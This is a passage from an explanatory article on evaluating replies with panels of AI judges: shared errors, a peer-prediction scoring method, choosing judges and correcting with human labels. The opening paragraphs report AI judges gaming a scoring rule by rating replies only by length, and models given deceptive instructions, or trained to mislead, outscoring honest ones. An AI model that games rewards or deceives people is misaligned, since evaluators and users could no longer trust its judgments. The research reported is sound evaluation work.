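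The reward for shared errors can be much larger than under CA. If two models judge replies only by length, each answer predicts the other perfectly, and both earn 0.69 on average. That is about ten times the 0.066 they would earn for careful work, whereas under CA the shortcut would earn almost three times as much as careful work. The expert's predictions would have to reflect the shortcut, but it could learn this from examples. In the experiments, it received the source's and target's answers to three other questions before each prediction.

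The second theorem applies less well to models that share training data. It can cover a varied population of models trained on similar text, as long as the panel is a random sample of that population. Several fine-tuned copies of one model are not independent draws, and neither are experts from a different, much weaker family.

No experiment in the paper isolates mistakes that models share because of their training data. The closest one gave the same deceptive instructions to one, two or three of four Llama models. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half of the group. But with a 360-million-parameter expert, a model would on average have raised its score by switching to honesty, even when most of the models were deceptive.

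Qiu and colleagues also checked whether the method just rewards answers that resemble the majority's. They used models from three different families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones, and weaker experts still did better. They found the same with a model that ordinary training on human feedback had taught to mislead people. These tests answer the objection about majorities, but honest models from different families can still believe the same falsehood. If they do, one would expect the negative result for general knowledge, although Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' beliefs differ more outside science and mathematics.

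### Choosing the judges

Egami and Shin recommend using judges from a mix of developers. Experiments by Khalaf and colleagues also support a more specific rule, which is to add the judge that provides the most information about the right answer beyond what the existing judges provide. On the four tasks for which they report the comparison, two or three judges chosen this way did about as well as the whole pool. The rule also worked better than starting with the most accurate or the cheapest judges.

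The best model to add sometimes comes from the same developer. When the task was to predict which of two replies people preferred, their method could choose from four Gemma and three Qwen models. For most budgets, it called two Gemma models almost exclusively, because they provided the most information for their cost. An organiser can therefore start with the developer's name, but should also measure how much the models' errors overlap.

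Randomly varying the wording of the instructions, which Egami and Shin also suggest, can help if a particular wording misleads several judges. The organiser can check this by measuring the error correlation between two models on gold-labelled tasks, once with the same wording and once with different wordings. If the correlation hardly falls, it comes mostly from something other than the shared wording.

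Calling the same judge repeatedly helps even less with shared errors, because it averages out the randomness in the judge's answers but not the judge's bias. Khalaf and colleagues sorted prompts by how often the judges were right and found that extra calls helped on prompts where most answers were correct, but tended to reinforce the error where most were wrong.

Grouping dependent judges prevents a large family from outvoting everyone else. In the example of the two models that always agree, the organiser would count them as one vote, and the third judge's label would win because that judge is more accurate. The diagnostics described earlier can suggest which judges belong together.

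Of these measures, only human gold labels can reveal a mistake that all the judges share. They also let the organiser learn how the judges' errors are correlated. A model by Khalaf and colleagues, trained on labelled prompts, predicted error correlations on new prompts to within 4% on average for six of seven tasks. On the smallest dataset, it recovered about five sixths of the correlation. New prompts from a different source could lead to different shared errors, so the organiser should keep collecting gold labels as the work changes.

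To estimate an overall rate, such as the share of good replies, the organiser doesn't need to model the dependence between judges. Suppose a panel of AI judges rates 62% of 5,000 replies as good. People then label a random 200 of those replies and find that the panel's rate is seven percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 55%, however the judges' errors are related. Egami and Shin discuss how to combine this kind of correction with their own method when some gold labels are available.

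The panel adds more to the human labels when it is more accurate. With 200 human labels alone, the standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points if half of the replies are good. A panel that is wrong on 5% of replies would reduce it to about 1.7, but one that is wrong on 20% would reduce it only to 3.2. In the second case, about 40 more human labels would reduce the standard error as much as the whole panel does.
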